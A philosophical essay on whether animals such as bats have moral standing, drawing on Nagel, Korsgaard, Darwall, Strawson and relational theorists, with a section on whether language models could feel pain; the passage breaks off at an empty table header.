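Rolston's case for the tigers of Chitwan assumes that a tiger has a claim on people. One could support that assumption by pointing out that a tiger, unlike grass, has a point of view, so its life can go well or badly for the tiger itself. The best-known discussion of an animal's point of view, an essay about bats by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, is about the mind and draws no ethical conclusion.

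### The bats in the woodwork

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) writes that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is nothing it is like to be a brick warming in the sun, but there presumably is something it is like to be the dog lying next to it. The phrase is a little misleading, because people usually ask "What is it like?" when they want a comparison. Nagel explains in a footnote that he means how things are for the creature itself, whether or not they resemble anything in our experience.

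Nagel wanted an animal that nearly everyone believes to be conscious but whose experience is hard to imagine. People start to doubt whether wasps and flounders have experiences, but few doubt that bats do, because they are mammals. Most bats find their way by echolocation. A bat gives out rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and its brain compares them with the echoes to work out an object's distance, size, shape, movement and texture about as precisely as we can by sight. In the anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) recalls that bats were nesting in the woodwork of his house in Pennsylvania at the time. Occasionally one got lost and flew around indoors, which alarmed him and, he supposes, the bat.

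A person can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel argues that this would tell her only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for a bat to be a bat. She can draw only on her own experience, and she cannot turn that into a bat's by adding or removing parts.

Nagel thinks we can form a "schematic" idea of a bat's experience, although many readers have concluded that we can know nothing about it. He thinks an animal's build and behaviour justify us in believing that bats feel "some versions of pain, fear, hunger, and lust", but that we cannot grasp exactly how these feel to a bat. This limit is a matter of degree. Nagel mentions that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine a bat's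 sonar roughly. He also cannot fully grasp the experience of a person who has been deaf and blind from birth, but he does not doubt that such a person has experiences. Similarly, Martians who could not imagine human experience would be wrong to conclude that humans have none.

Nagel used the bat to make a point about the relation between mind and body. Scientists usually understand a thing better by describing it without relying on how it appears to humans. Lightning looks a certain way to us, but a Martian without eyes could still understand it as an electrical discharge. The same kind of description of a bat's brain would leave out how things are for the bat, which is what we wanted to understand. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how the mind could be physical, not that it isn't physical. Looking back, he calls the bat "just a subsidiary step" in this argument.

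Knowing that bats have a point of view does not settle how we should treat them. Suppose a homeowner is thinking of sealing his attic during the day, while bats are asleep inside, which would starve them. He could accept everything in Nagel's essay, agree that there is something it is like for a bat to starve, and still ask why that should matter to him, and any answer would need a premise about value.

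### The man in the next bed

Nagel defended a suitable premise five years later in a series of lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979). The most important distinction in the lectures is between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. A reason is agent-relative if we cannot state it without referring to the person who has it. If a new road would benefit Jones and harm Smith, Jones's interest gives him a reason to want the road, and Smith's gives him a reason to oppose it. A reason is agent-neutral if we can state it without such a reference. If something would reduce the amount of misery in the world, that is a reason for anyone to want it.

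Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns, lying beside another burn victim, who is groaning. The man says he understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks why his neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

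In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) considers three possibilities: pain is not bad at all, it is bad only for whoever has it, or it is simply bad. Hardly anyone can believe the first while watching somebody put a hand on a hot stove. The second has the odd consequence that you would have a reason to take an aspirin for your headache, but there would be no reason, apart from your own point of view, for you to have it. Everyone who tried to avoid pain would be pursuing something that mattered only to them. Nagel admits that this is not a contradiction. He finds it self-evident that pain is simply bad, so he has trouble finding anything more certain to argue from. He adds that when we are in pain, the fact that it is ours is not part of what seems bad about it, and our thought is more like "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

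Put together, the essay and the lectures yield this argument:

1. Bats feel pain.
2. Pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, whoever is in pain.
3. Therefore, everyone has a reason to want a bat's pain to stop.
4. If a being's pain gives everyone such a reason, whether or not the pain affects anyone else, then that being has moral standing.
5. Therefore, bats have moral standing.

If the argument works, moral standing is not limited to human beings, but the argument gives no reason to extend it to trees. Nagel leaves open whether anything has value independently of all interests and desires, and thinks the temptation to believe so is strongest with beauty.

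### Could a bat feel nothing?

At the end of the bat essay, Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experience without depending on empathy or imagination. It would describe what an experience is like, at least in part, in terms that a creature incapable of having it could understand. We might begin by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. Comparing red to the sound of a trumpet is no use, but the structure of sight may be easier to convey. A blind person can learn, for example, that orange lies between red and yellow and that things look smaller as they move away. In his lectures, Nagel suggests that we could study the structure of a sense we lack by observing creatures that have it. Even a very complete account would always leave something out, such as exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach.

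In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, the philosopher Kathleen Akins (1993) uses neuroscience to investigate a bat's experience and concludes that bats may have no point of view at all. Salzani (2022), in *Looking at Bats*, gives a detailed and hostile account of her argument. The zoologist Donald Griffin, who with Robert Galambos discovered echolocation in bats, had suggested that listening takes the place of seeing for them, and Richard Dawkins thought that they might use echoes to form something like images. Akins doubts this, because sound is a poor source of information about space. A bat has to make the sound itself, wait for the echo and cope with interference, and most bats can't detect anything more than about three metres away. A hunting bat goes through the same three stages every time: searching for an insect, approaching it and catching it.

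Akins asks readers to imagine piloting a bat from the inside, using a panel of instruments to work its wings. The bat does so little processing between hearing an echo and moving its wings that the pilot could do the job without working out what was outside. She concludes that the bat's sonar probably does not give it an experience of a world of objects.

Salzani objects that Akins generalises from one activity in one species, the moustached bat, and ignores bats' social lives and eyesight. Some bats eat fruit and do not use echolocation. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* also argues that the scientific evidence does not show bats to be automatons. Salzani also objects to the words "boring" and "myopic", which are unkind descriptions of a bat but do not make Akins's argument wrong.

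Her evidence concerns hunting by sonar, which matters more for ethics. Someone lying in a dark room with a migraine may perceive very little of her surroundings but still be in pain. Similarly, a bat might have no picture of the moth it is chasing and still suffer from hunger or a broken wing. To show that the householder may ignore starving bats, Akins would have to establish that they feel no hunger or pain, and the way they hunt is weak evidence for that.

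Griffin accused Nagel of "paralytic perfectionism", meaning that Nagel discouraged research by demanding perfect knowledge. The charge was unfair. Nagel recalls that his long conversations with Griffin in 1973 and 1974 helped persuade Griffin to write a book on animal awareness. The misunderstanding has lasted. When Carolyn Ristau described what Griffin and others had discovered about the experiences of bats, she took Nagel to mean that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel replied in 2024 that she had seriously misrepresented him, and that these discoveries were the kind he had hoped for when he proposed an objective phenomenology.

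Marchesini's *Feeling Like a Bat* (2025) repeats the misunderstanding but makes a useful point about ancestry. Marchesini accuses Nagel of sealing each species inside its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it and acts in it. On this reading of Nagel, a bat is as alien as a Martian. But bats and people have inherited many traits from common ancestors, so their worlds overlap. Because both have inherited similar emotional responses, a person can share in a bat's fear without pretending that the bat is a small human being. Marchesini also mentions Daniel Kish, a blind man who rides a mountain bike by making clicks and listening to the echoes.

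Nagel had already allowed for people like Kish in his footnote, but shared ancestry strengthens the claim that bats feel pain. Pain, fear and hunger are probably much older than either bats or humans, so we are much more likely to share them with bats than we are to share sonar. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, says that scientists now find it less controversial that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences. He cites the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness as one sign of this, and doubts that the idea was ever very controversial among pet owners.

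Being curious about animals' senses does not make people kind to them, because wanting to know how an animal perceives the world is not in itself a reason not to hurt it. In 1793 and 1794, the Italian biologist Lazzaro Spallanzani investigated how bats fly in complete darkness. Salzani reports that he tore out their eyes or pierced them with hot wire, and that he blocked the bats' ears with wax and burned them.

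### Does it matter whose pain it is?

An anthropocentrist can agree with Nagel about the man in the next bed, because she can hold that everyone has a reason to want any human being's pain to stop. Her principle is agent-neutral in Nagel's sense because it does not refer back to the person who has the reason. Even a visiting Martian would have a reason to want the man to feel better. But the principle does not cover bats or other nonhuman animals, so the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons does not show that animals matter.

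Nagel's explanation is harder for her to accept. He says we should want the neighbour's pain to stop because it is awful to feel. If that is why, the neighbour's species matters no more than which bed he is in. She would have to say that awful feelings count only when human beings have them, and then explain why. This resembles the Routleys' demand for a trait that justifies the limit, but it is more pointed because what she has already said is wrong with pain also applies to a bat's pain.

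She might answer that pain is less bad for a bat. The burned man may dread the next change of dressing, remember the fire and wonder whether he will ever work again. A bat presumably does none of this. But that shows only that burns are often worse for people. Pain is sometimes worse for the bat, because nobody can reassure it, as a nurse can reassure the man, that the pain will be gone by evening.

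Nagel thinks that an injured person with one dose of painkiller should give it to an injured stranger whose pain is much worse. A vet with one dose, an injured dog and an injured bat would want to know which animal was suffering more, but a schematic idea of a bat's pain may not tell her. An objective phenomenology would be most useful in cases like this, because it might show how intense the pain was and how long it lasted, even if it could not convey how the pain feels.

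J. L. Mackie denied that anything is objectively bad, arguing that objective values would have to be strange things, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replies that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who considers it objectively has a reason to want it to stop, and not an extra ingredient of the world. Others say that nothing matters from a sufficiently detached point of view. Nagel answers that a detached observer still has to take account of how things seem to those living in the world, and to them pain seems bad. These replies do not prove that pain is objectively bad, and Nagel does not think they could. But the same doubts apply to human pain, so they do not support the view that human pain matters and a bat's does not.

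The argument covers more than pain. If a man wants to play all of Beethoven's piano sonatas by heart, he has a reason to practise, but Nagel thinks other people have little reason to care whether he succeeds, because he chose the ambition. In Nagel's view, they do have reason to care about involuntary desires and about general goods such as health, food, physical comfort and life. A bat's desires are presumably almost all involuntary, so the argument has the odd result that other people have reason to care about a larger share of a bat's desires than of a pianist's.

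We still have to ask how much the householder owes the bats. Nagel says he will not discuss how people get from reasons to a conclusion about what to do. Other reasons may outweigh a bat's suffering. If the bats were making the householder's children ill, he would have a strong reason to get rid of them, but not to starve them if he could let them out first.

A reason to want pain to stop may also fall short of a duty *to* the one in pain. Nagel describes a car accident in which your friends are badly injured. You need a car to take them to hospital, but the only adult nearby is a frightened old woman who has locked herself in her bathroom. You could twist her grandchild's arm until she tells you where the car keys are. The child's pain would be a much smaller evil than leaving your friends without help, but twisting the arm still seems wrong. Nagel thinks people may have claims not to be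 maltreated that are separate from the badness of their pain, though he is not sure such claims can be justified. The argument about bats does not show that bats have these claims. Stephen Darwall would doubt that they do, because he ties what people owe one another to their ability to hold one another to account. If bats have no such claims, it could be right to torment one bat to spare two others the same pain.

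### Kant's indirect duties

Kant gave animals much less than this. According to Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, a summary of her 2018 book, he thought people have a duty to be kind to animals but owe it to themselves. His reason, she says, was that cruelty, indifference or ingratitude to animals encourages the same behaviour towards human beings, and so makes people less capable of virtue. On this view, a householder who starves the bats wrongs himself, much as he would if he ruined his character with drink.

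Korsgaard, an American philosopher in Kant's tradition, calls the second part incoherent. A person can be cruel to a bat only if the bat can suffer from cruelty, and in that case the usual objections to cruelty apply. "Incoherent" may be too strong, because a man might become callous by torturing realistic dolls without wronging them. But dolls cannot suffer, and the householder becomes callous by ignoring bats that really are starving in the attic. It is hard to explain why ignoring them is bad for his character without admitting that their suffering gives him a reason to stop.

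Kant had a better argument for excluding animals. He thought that rational beings make the moral law for themselves and one another. Nagel (2019) explains in *What We Owe a Rabbit*, his review of Korsgaard's book, that rational beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. As far as anyone knows, other animals cannot, so they have no part in making the law. Kant concluded that people owe them no duties.

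Korsgaard replies that a being may be protected by a law that it had no part in making. Adults make laws against neglecting babies, after all. That shows only that moral laws *could* protect animals. To show that they do, she argues from what people take for granted whenever they act:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason treats her own aims as good, and expects others to recognise them as good too.
2. In doing so, she treats herself as an end, which means that her good is worth pursuing for her own sake.
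3. Much of her good, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain and fear, belongs to her because she is an animal, not because she is rational.
4. She therefore values herself partly as a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
5. All sentient animals are creatures of this kind.
6. Therefore, she must treat all sentient animals as ends.

If this is right, thinking that his own meals matter commits the householder to caring whether the bats eat.

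Someone closer to Kant could reject the fourth step. They could say that lunch is worth having because a rational person has decided to have it, and that hunger alone is only a bodily fact. A bat makes no rational decisions, so its hunger would not make food worth having. Korsgaard answers that although only rational beings can regard themselves as ends, it does not follow that they value themselves only as rational beings. That seems true, but her opponent could still value only rational choice.

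Nagel's lectures suggest a better answer. The burned man's pain is bad before he decides that he wants it to stop, and that is why he wants it to stop. If so, the value of relief from pain does not come from anyone's choice, and it is irrelevant that bats cannot choose as people do. This helps explain why Nagel finds Korsgaard's revision of Kant "completely convincing".

Korsgaard does not rely on the argument from marginal cases, because she thinks it is a mistake to compare animals with infants or severely impaired people. An infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a different kind of being from an adult. Something has gone wrong when a person with dementia cannot reason, but not when a rabbit cannot. This gives defenders of the human limit a better account of infants than the Routleys allowed them. But it explains only why Kantians may include infants, and it would not undermine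 her own argument for including animals.

### Whose life is more important?

Korsgaard supports her view with the claim that everything good is good *for* someone, and everything important is important *to* someone. She calls such value "tethered". So when somebody says that human beings are more important than rabbits, she asks to whom. Human beings may be more important to us, but a rabbit's life is more important to the rabbit than any of ours is, and there is no further point of view from which to rank them.

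Bernard Williams started from much the same idea and used it to defend loyalty to the human species. Such loyalty may explain why people put human beings first, but it does not explain why the rabbit's good should count for less to an impartial judge, and Korsgaard thinks it should not.

Korsgaard argues that there is "something imponderable" about comparing a rabbit's death with a person's. One might object that the rabbit has less to lose, since she makes no long-term plans and has never heard any music. Korsgaard replies that music is not good for a creature that cannot appreciate it, so the rabbit is no worse off without it. And however little the rabbit's life contains, it contains everything that can ever be good or bad for her, except perhaps the lives of her young.

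If the two deaths cannot be compared, however, Korsgaard cannot say that they are equally bad either. Suppose a boat has room for a human being or a rabbit, but not both. Korsgaard can say that a human rescuer may favour her own kind. Many people would also think that the human being has more to lose, and that even a Martian rescuer should see this, but Korsgaard's account of value seems to rule that out.

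Nagel reports that she considers whether partiality would justify killing animals in an emergency, such as an outbreak of plague spread by rats. He replies that even if it would, this is very different from killing animals for the pleasure of eating them. He thinks that if her position prevailed, it would bring about one of the largest moral changes in human history.

But Nagel also points out that if everything is good or bad only for particular individuals, it is not clear why anyone should care about what is bad for somebody else. Korsgaard needs Kant's theory to answer this. She tries to derive concern for animals from something that everyone who acts already accepts, but she first has to persuade us of Kant's account of action. In his own lectures, Nagel avoids the question by maintaining from the start that pain is simply bad. His argument is much shorter, but it depends on a judgement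 that he can only call self-evident.

The difference affects what they can say about shooting the feral goats to save the island's plants. If pain is simply bad, we can at least ask whether the cull would reduce pain overall. Korsgaard does not think that the goods of different creatures can be added together, since no creature enjoys the total. She also thinks that a species has no value in itself, and that the community of plants matters only because animals depend on it. Her view gives a botanist little support for saving the plants. Nagel offers only a little more by noting that she leaves out aesthetic value, which he suspects explains much of people's attachment to species.

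Both views also seem to imply too much. If a bat's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, that reason remains when an owl is eating the bat. Korsgaard says that utilitarians who defend animals are committed to abolishing predation if people ever learn how. Prey would then multiply, so people would have to control the prey's breeding, and no animal would be wild. She compares this to gentrification, in which one community has to leave so that a more agreeable one can move in. The animals alive now would not benefit, because others would replace them.

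This is a good reason not to redesign nature, though it does not settle whether someone who sees an owl catch a bat should intervene. Korsgaard calls her arguments here tentative, and concedes that people cannot treat all animals as their moral standards require. She is more definite that people should not eat animals or experiment on them, and that they may keep pets or working animals only if this is compatible with the animals' good and society protects the animals from their owners. On her view, Spallanzani's experiments were obviously wrong, and so, probably, were some more recent ones that Akins describes, in which researchers inserted electrical probes into bats' brains to study how bats process sound. Korsgaard's ethics may therefore forbid some of the research from which we could learn more about what bats feel.

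### Machines that write about pain

If pain is bad whoever has it, it should not matter whether the one in pain is a bat or an AI system. It is hard, though, to find out whether an AI system feels anything. Nagel pointed out in 1974 that a robot might behave like a person and experience nothing. He added in a footnote that perhaps no such robot is possible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person would also have experiences. But he thought no one could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

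Several kinds of evidence together suggest that bats feel pain. They share ancestors with people, have similar nervous systems, and behave as if injuries hurt. A language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of human text, has no such ancestors and no body to injure. That leaves its behaviour, which consists mostly of words. People have written a great deal about pain, so a model that has learned to continue their writing will produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any. Bats don't learn their reactions to injury from human writing. A model's statement that it feels nothing doesn't deserve much trust either, because it may also be a product of training.

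Marchesini contrasts the bat, which is only partly different from us, with the Martian, which is truly alien. A language model is easier to talk to than either, but its origins may have less in common with ours than a Martian's would, since a Martian would presumably have evolved and have a body to protect.

Marchesini lists several ways to study an animal's mind, including brain imaging and tests of its preferences and problem-solving. Not all work equally well on a language model. If a rat gives up food to avoid a shock, the best explanation is that the shock hurts. Researchers could tell a model that it will suffer pain if it chooses the highest-scoring answer, and see whether it chooses another. But the model might give up the points only because people in similar stories do.

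Looking inside the model is more promising, because engineers can record its computations in far more detail than anyone can record a living bat's brain. They might find that its reports of distress depend entirely on the wording of the question. Or they might find a lasting internal state that causes the reports and also changes how the model behaves in other tasks. The second result would show that the reports were about something real in the model, but not that the model felt distress, because on Nagel's view a state can play this role in a system that experiences nothing.

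A well-established sign of experience in animals may be weak evidence of experience in a machine. Marchesini says that a sense of self emerges even in nematode worms, because they distinguish their own movements from changes in their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner may have to make the same distinction to avoid furniture, but few people will conclude that it has a sense of self. Anyone who takes the worm more seriously is probably relying on the fact that it is an animal with a nervous system. Nobody has that background evidence for a machine, so we can't assume that a test that works for animals will also work for machines.

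Tests on today's models can therefore rule out some bad reasons for believing that the models suffer, and may find features that a particular theory connects with consciousness, but they cannot show that the theory is right. People still have to act without knowing, and Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, treats humans, other animals and AI together as a problem of risk and precaution. Precaution is easier with bats than with language models. The householder does not need to know exactly how hunger feels to a bat to let the bats out before he seals the attic. With a language model, it is unclear whether there is anyone to protect and, if there is, whether switching the model off would harm or relieve it.

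## Can we owe anything to beings that cannot hold us to account?

A householder might not owe anything to the bats in the attic, even if everyone has a reason to want them not to starve. When one person owes another something, the second person can usually insist on it, complain if they don't get it, or let the matter drop. Bats can't do any of this, and neither can infants or wetlands.

### A foot on yours

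The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks that moral obligations exist only because people can hold one another to account. He calls the stance from which they do this the second-person standpoint, because one person addresses another as "you". Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains it with the example of a man standing on your foot. You could give him either of two reasons to move.

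The first reason for him to move is that he is hurting you. If he feels sympathy, he will see this as an agent-neutral reason, like the reason Nagel's burned man has to want his neighbour's pain to stop. You could make him aware of it with a grimace, without speaking.

The second reason comes from your demand that he get off. You make it either because it is your foot or as a representative of the moral community, whose members expect one another not to stand on people's feet. He can accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it, and therefore that you may complain if he stays. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal. A review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, the 2006 book in which he developed the idea, describes a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. The private's reason to obey does not depend on whether the push-ups will do any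 good, and if he refuses, he in some sense wrongs the sergeant.

Schaab (2023), in *Second-Personal Approaches to Moral Obligation*, shows that the two reasons don't always support the same act. Suppose the man would somehow reduce the total number of painful stampings in the world by leaving his foot where it is. The badness of pain would then count in favour of leaving it there, but he would still have an obligation to you to move it. Conversely, a person may have good reason to smile at strangers in the park, because it cheers them up a little, without being obliged to.

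Darwall also imagines someone who never treads on anyone's foot and treats the rule against it as the weightiest possible reason, but denies that he answers to anybody for keeping it. Darwall thinks this person does not respect others as persons and cannot consistently believe that he has an obligation to avoid their feet. His rule is like a rule of logic. Someone who contradicts himself makes a mistake, but normally nobody has the standing to demand that he stop. Darwall concludes that facts about how good or bad the world would be can never establish an obligation by themselves, because an obligation requires somebody with the authority to demand the act.

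This explains why the man apologises to you and not to the people watching, and why only you can tell him to forget about it. But it seems to leave out the bats. Korsgaard notes in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that anyone who addresses a demand to another person supposes she has the authority to bind him by it. A bat doesn't suppose it has any such authority. It may shriek if someone treads on it, but the shriek gives a reason only in the way your grimace does. Infants are in the same position, and a wetland can't express pain at all.

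### Who can complain for a bat?

Darwall has a partial answer, because he thinks that people other than the victim can also hold a wrongdoer to account. As Schaab explains, the victim has an "individual authority" to resent what the wrongdoer did, but every member of the moral community, including the wrongdoer, has a "representative authority" to blame him. Darwall's theory also allows for obligations that people owe to nobody in particular, and Schaab mentions preserving the environment as a possible example. Someone who breaks such an obligation acts wrongly without wronging anyone. The community can therefore demand that the householder let the bats out before he seals the attic, even if he does not owe this to the bats.

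Darwall thinks a demand can be in force without anyone voicing it, and by "the moral community" he means an ideal, not any actual group of people. So the householder has no excuse even if all his neighbours dislike bats. The last man has no excuse either, even though everyone else is dead, because he can still hold himself to account.

For Darwall, the community may demand that we follow a principle if no one could reasonably reject it as a basis for holding people to account, and an act is wrong if it breaks such a principle. Suppose a principle lets householders starve bats. We might reject it because people who starve bats become dangerous to other people, but that gives us only an indirect duty regarding bats, of the kind Kant described. Or we might reject it because starving is terrible for the bats, but then we have already decided that their suffering counts, which Darwall's test does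 not establish. An anthropocentrist and a sentientist could therefore both accept his account of obligation and still disagree about whether the suffering of bats counts.

Another possibility is to let somebody speak for the bats. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose theory also relies on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, considered this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Trustees would judge principles on the animals' behalf, and people would have to give up any principle that a trustee could reasonably reject. This resembles Christopher Stone's proposal for trees, but applies to morality rather than law. Scanlon thought his theory could accommodate trustees but did not adopt the idea. He preferred to say that an animal's pain is bad and gives people reasons to prevent it.

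Appointing trustees answers the objection that bats cannot speak for themselves. When parents object on behalf of a baby, nobody infers that only the parents were wronged. But a trustee for rats would have no reason to settle for less protection than a trustee for babies, so the proposal may give rats an equal claim to life, which is much more than most opponents of cruelty want. The proposal also doesn't settle which beings should have trustees. If we appoint one for the bats and none for a stick of chalk, we do so because we already think that things can go badly for a bat.

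The difficulty may come from tying having a claim too closely to being able to make one. According to the philosopher Michael Thompson, one being can owe something to another only if each can think of the other as a "you" whom it could wrong. He includes infants because they belong to a kind of being that normally has this ability, but bats do not. R. Jay Wallace holds that a claim exists whether or not anyone has standing to press it. He writes about persons, but one could extend the idea to bats, since a being would not have to speak for itself to have a claim. Schaab doubts that Wallace can explain how an interest gives rise to a claim, since most interests put nobody under an obligation. A woman who buys a raffle ticket has an interest in winning, but nobody owes her the prize unless her number comes up. This is a gap in Wallace's theory, but it affects people's claims as much as those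 of bats, so it is no reason to exclude bats.

### Blaming and managing

The English philosopher P. F. Strawson connected responsibility with feelings such as resentment in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. When we are open to feeling them towards someone, we take the participant stance. If a colleague insults you at lunch, you resent it and expect an apology. If you then learn that he has dementia, you will probably stop resenting it and start thinking about how to keep him calm. You have moved to the objective stance, in which you see him as a case to understand and deal with, or as someone "to be managed, handled, cured or trained", as Behdadi quotes Strawson in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*. People commonly take this stance towards young children and animals.

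The objective stance is compatible with kindness. Strawson thought civilised people still treat those they exempt from blame differently from stones or furniture. A vet who sedates a snarling dog does not resent it and may care a great deal about it.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that others can fairly hold an agent responsible only if it has an ability they call guidance control. An agent has this ability when the process that produces its behaviour is the agent's own and responds to reasons.

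If the householder seals the attic because a hypnotist planted the urge, the process that moves him is not his own. If he is so terrified of bats that he would seal the attic even with his daughter inside, the terror may be his own, but it does not respond to reasons. But if he merely wants to finish before lunch, and would have waited if his daughter had been up there, the process is his own and responds to reasons, so he has guidance control and we can blame him. The bats presumably lack guidance control, at least where moral reasons are concerned. Neither condition depends on species, so a Martian or an AI system could in principle meet both.

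Behdadi thinks that the usual way of exempting animals from responsibility overlooks the distinction between being a target of blame and being a source of claims. People who take the participant stance see others as both, which includes seeing them as able to object to how they are treated. We may be right not to blame a dog, but we then tend to assume that it has no complaints to make either. Behdadi argues that this assumption makes people less perceptive. A nurse who thinks of a confused patient as someone who might object to rough handling is more likely to notice when he flinches. Behdadi concludes that we have moral reasons to see every moral patient as a source of claims, whatever its abilities. Imagining that it might address us is enough to change how we see it.

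This may be good advice for the householder, but it does not show that bats have claims. Darwall (2006), in *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, criticises Scanlon for appealing to the value that relations of mutual respect have for us, which Darwall considers the wrong kind of reason for a moral obligation. Similarly, if treating bats as sources of claims would make us more perceptive, that is a reason to treat them that way, but not evidence that they have claims. Behdadi's proposal also applies only to beings we already regard as moral patients, so it cannot help us identify moral patients.

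### A human role without human superiority

The philosopher Fiorella Battaglia draws on Strawson, Fischer and Ravizza in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026). She rejects the view that only human interests matter, but she thinks that ethics would lose its foundation if people also gave up the idea that humans are responsible for the well-being of others. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

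1. Persons differ from other creatures because others can hold them morally responsible. This is a burden and does not make them superior.
2. People hold one another responsible through reactive attitudes. Blame is not only a punishment, since it can also bring the critic and the wrongdoer to a shared understanding of what went wrong.
3. People can direct these attitudes at themselves, for example when they realise that they have failed to respect the boundaries of the environment. Battaglia calls this the "reflective dimension" of the participant stance.
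4. The participant stance could also include animals, artificial agents and ecosystems, if philosophers rebuilt it around "relational responsiveness" instead of exclusively human capacities. She calls this the "relational-expansive dimension".
5. The only good justification for human-centred norms is that they come down to norms of care and responsibility.
6. Therefore, ethics should remain human-centred, but in the sense that humans take responsibility for how they treat other beings and for what they feel towards them.

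Battaglia's model is the Indigenous steward who cares for the land as a living community. The conclusion resembles the idea of stewardship that John Passmore found in the Western tradition, though Battaglia bases it on emotion and relationships rather than a duty to look after creation.

People can hold themselves responsible for what they do to nature, but we cannot tell from their guilt whom they have wronged. People feel guilty about scratching a borrowed car, and they owe the apology to its owner. Similarly, an anthropocentrist who drains a wetland for a car park can feel guilty about it because the neighbours' road will now flood.

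Battaglia also speaks of resentment towards our own actions. Schaab quotes the philosopher Simon May, who says that to feel resentment is partly to believe that one "has been inexcusably wronged". If so, a person who feels resentment on behalf of a wetland must already believe that someone can wrong it, and her resentment cannot show that this belief is true.

The fourth step confuses being responsible with being owed something. Battaglia asks whether other entities could be suitable objects of "blame, praise, or moral accountability". A court that tried a pig for killing a child would treat the pig as such an object without benefiting it. If animals and ecosystems have moral standing, they need people to answer for how they treat them. Behdadi's distinction between targets of blame and sources of claims would help Battaglia, but guidance control does not, because it determines only who is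 responsible. An AI system that responded to reasons might be responsible for what it did without feeling anything.

It is also unclear what counts as relational responsiveness. A dog comes when someone calls it, while a river responds to a dam only in that water rises behind it. A chatbot responds more fluently than either, so on one natural reading it would have the best claim to take part, which is an odd result for an ethic that aims to protect nature. Battaglia also writes that moral obligations arise "primarily from our relationships and interdependencies with other human beings", which is hard to reconcile with including rivers on equal terms.

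Battaglia's conclusion is more convincing as a claim only about who must act. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can take responsibility for a wetland, and they can do so without believing that they matter more than anything else. Anthropocentrists, sentientists and ecocentrists could all accept this. Battaglia says that the most important philosophical task for environmental ethics is still to develop a non-anthropocentric theory of value, so she does not seem to think her account of responsibility already provides one.

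### Relations before properties

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the usual way of looking for such a theory. They hold that moral standing arises from how we encounter and relate to a being. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set out the inference that they oppose, which Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach:

1. A certain property is sufficient for moral standing.
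2. This being has that property.
3. Therefore, this being has moral standing.

Singer and Goodpaster both base moral standing on a property of the being itself, which is sentience for Singer and life for Goodpaster. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask how anyone could know which property is the right one, or whether a particular being has it. They also question what authorises humans to judge the standing of everything else.

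They reverse the order, arguing that we first respond to a being as something that matters or as a mere thing, and only afterwards find the properties that seem to justify our response. A family with a pet pig will soon talk about its moods, while a company that buys pigs by weight may never mention them. On this view, people make animals into a "what" instead of a "who" through language, technology and a lack of social relations, as in industrial farming. They apply the same approach to mountains and rivers, which lack consciousness and the other usual properties but which people depend on.

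They reach this position in different ways. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that when we encounter another person, we face an ethical demand before we know what that person is like. Levinas had human beings in mind, but Gunkel extends the idea to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh puts more emphasis on language and culture. He argues that when we call an AI system "just a machine", we are already taking a view of it shaped by a particular culture.

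Critics such as Henrik Skaug Sætra reply that the relational view still depends on properties, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. The family would not have grown attached to the pet pig if it had been completely unresponsive. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, which still matter as they appear to us within a relationship, but that the relationship comes first.

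This may be true of how people come to care about a pig, but it does not settle what makes them right to care. Sven Nyholm similarly accepts that we do not usually list a being's properties before deciding how to treat it, but thinks that its mental properties still help to determine which treatment is appropriate. Suppose that surgeons believe a paralysed woman is unconscious and operate on her without anaesthetic. A scan later shows that she was awake and in pain. The surgeons will think that they wronged her during the operation, even though none of them was then relating to her as someone who could feel.

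Other critics worry about relativism. Coeckelbergh replies that moral standing, once a community has established it, is a social fact that no individual can change at will. But the inferior standing of slaves was also a stable social fact in many societies. The two authors want to criticise exclusion of this kind, so they need a standard that does not come from the society's own practices. Levinas might supply one, because for him the other's demand comes before any social practice. We would then have to explain why a slave or a pig makes such a demand and a stick of chalk does not, which is hard to do without mentioning what each is like.

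### Robots and the people attached to them

Gunkel thinks that the standing of robots and AI systems can and should depend on the roles they play in human society. This avoids having to find out whether a machine feels anything. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, turn the idea into a framework for assessing AI products. It has four principles. Moral consideration comes from relationships instead of verified inner states, depends on how far a system can sustain a relationship, comes in degrees, and must take account of the energy and materials that the system consumes. They then sort interactions into four tiers:

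| Tier | Kind of interaction | Examples | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
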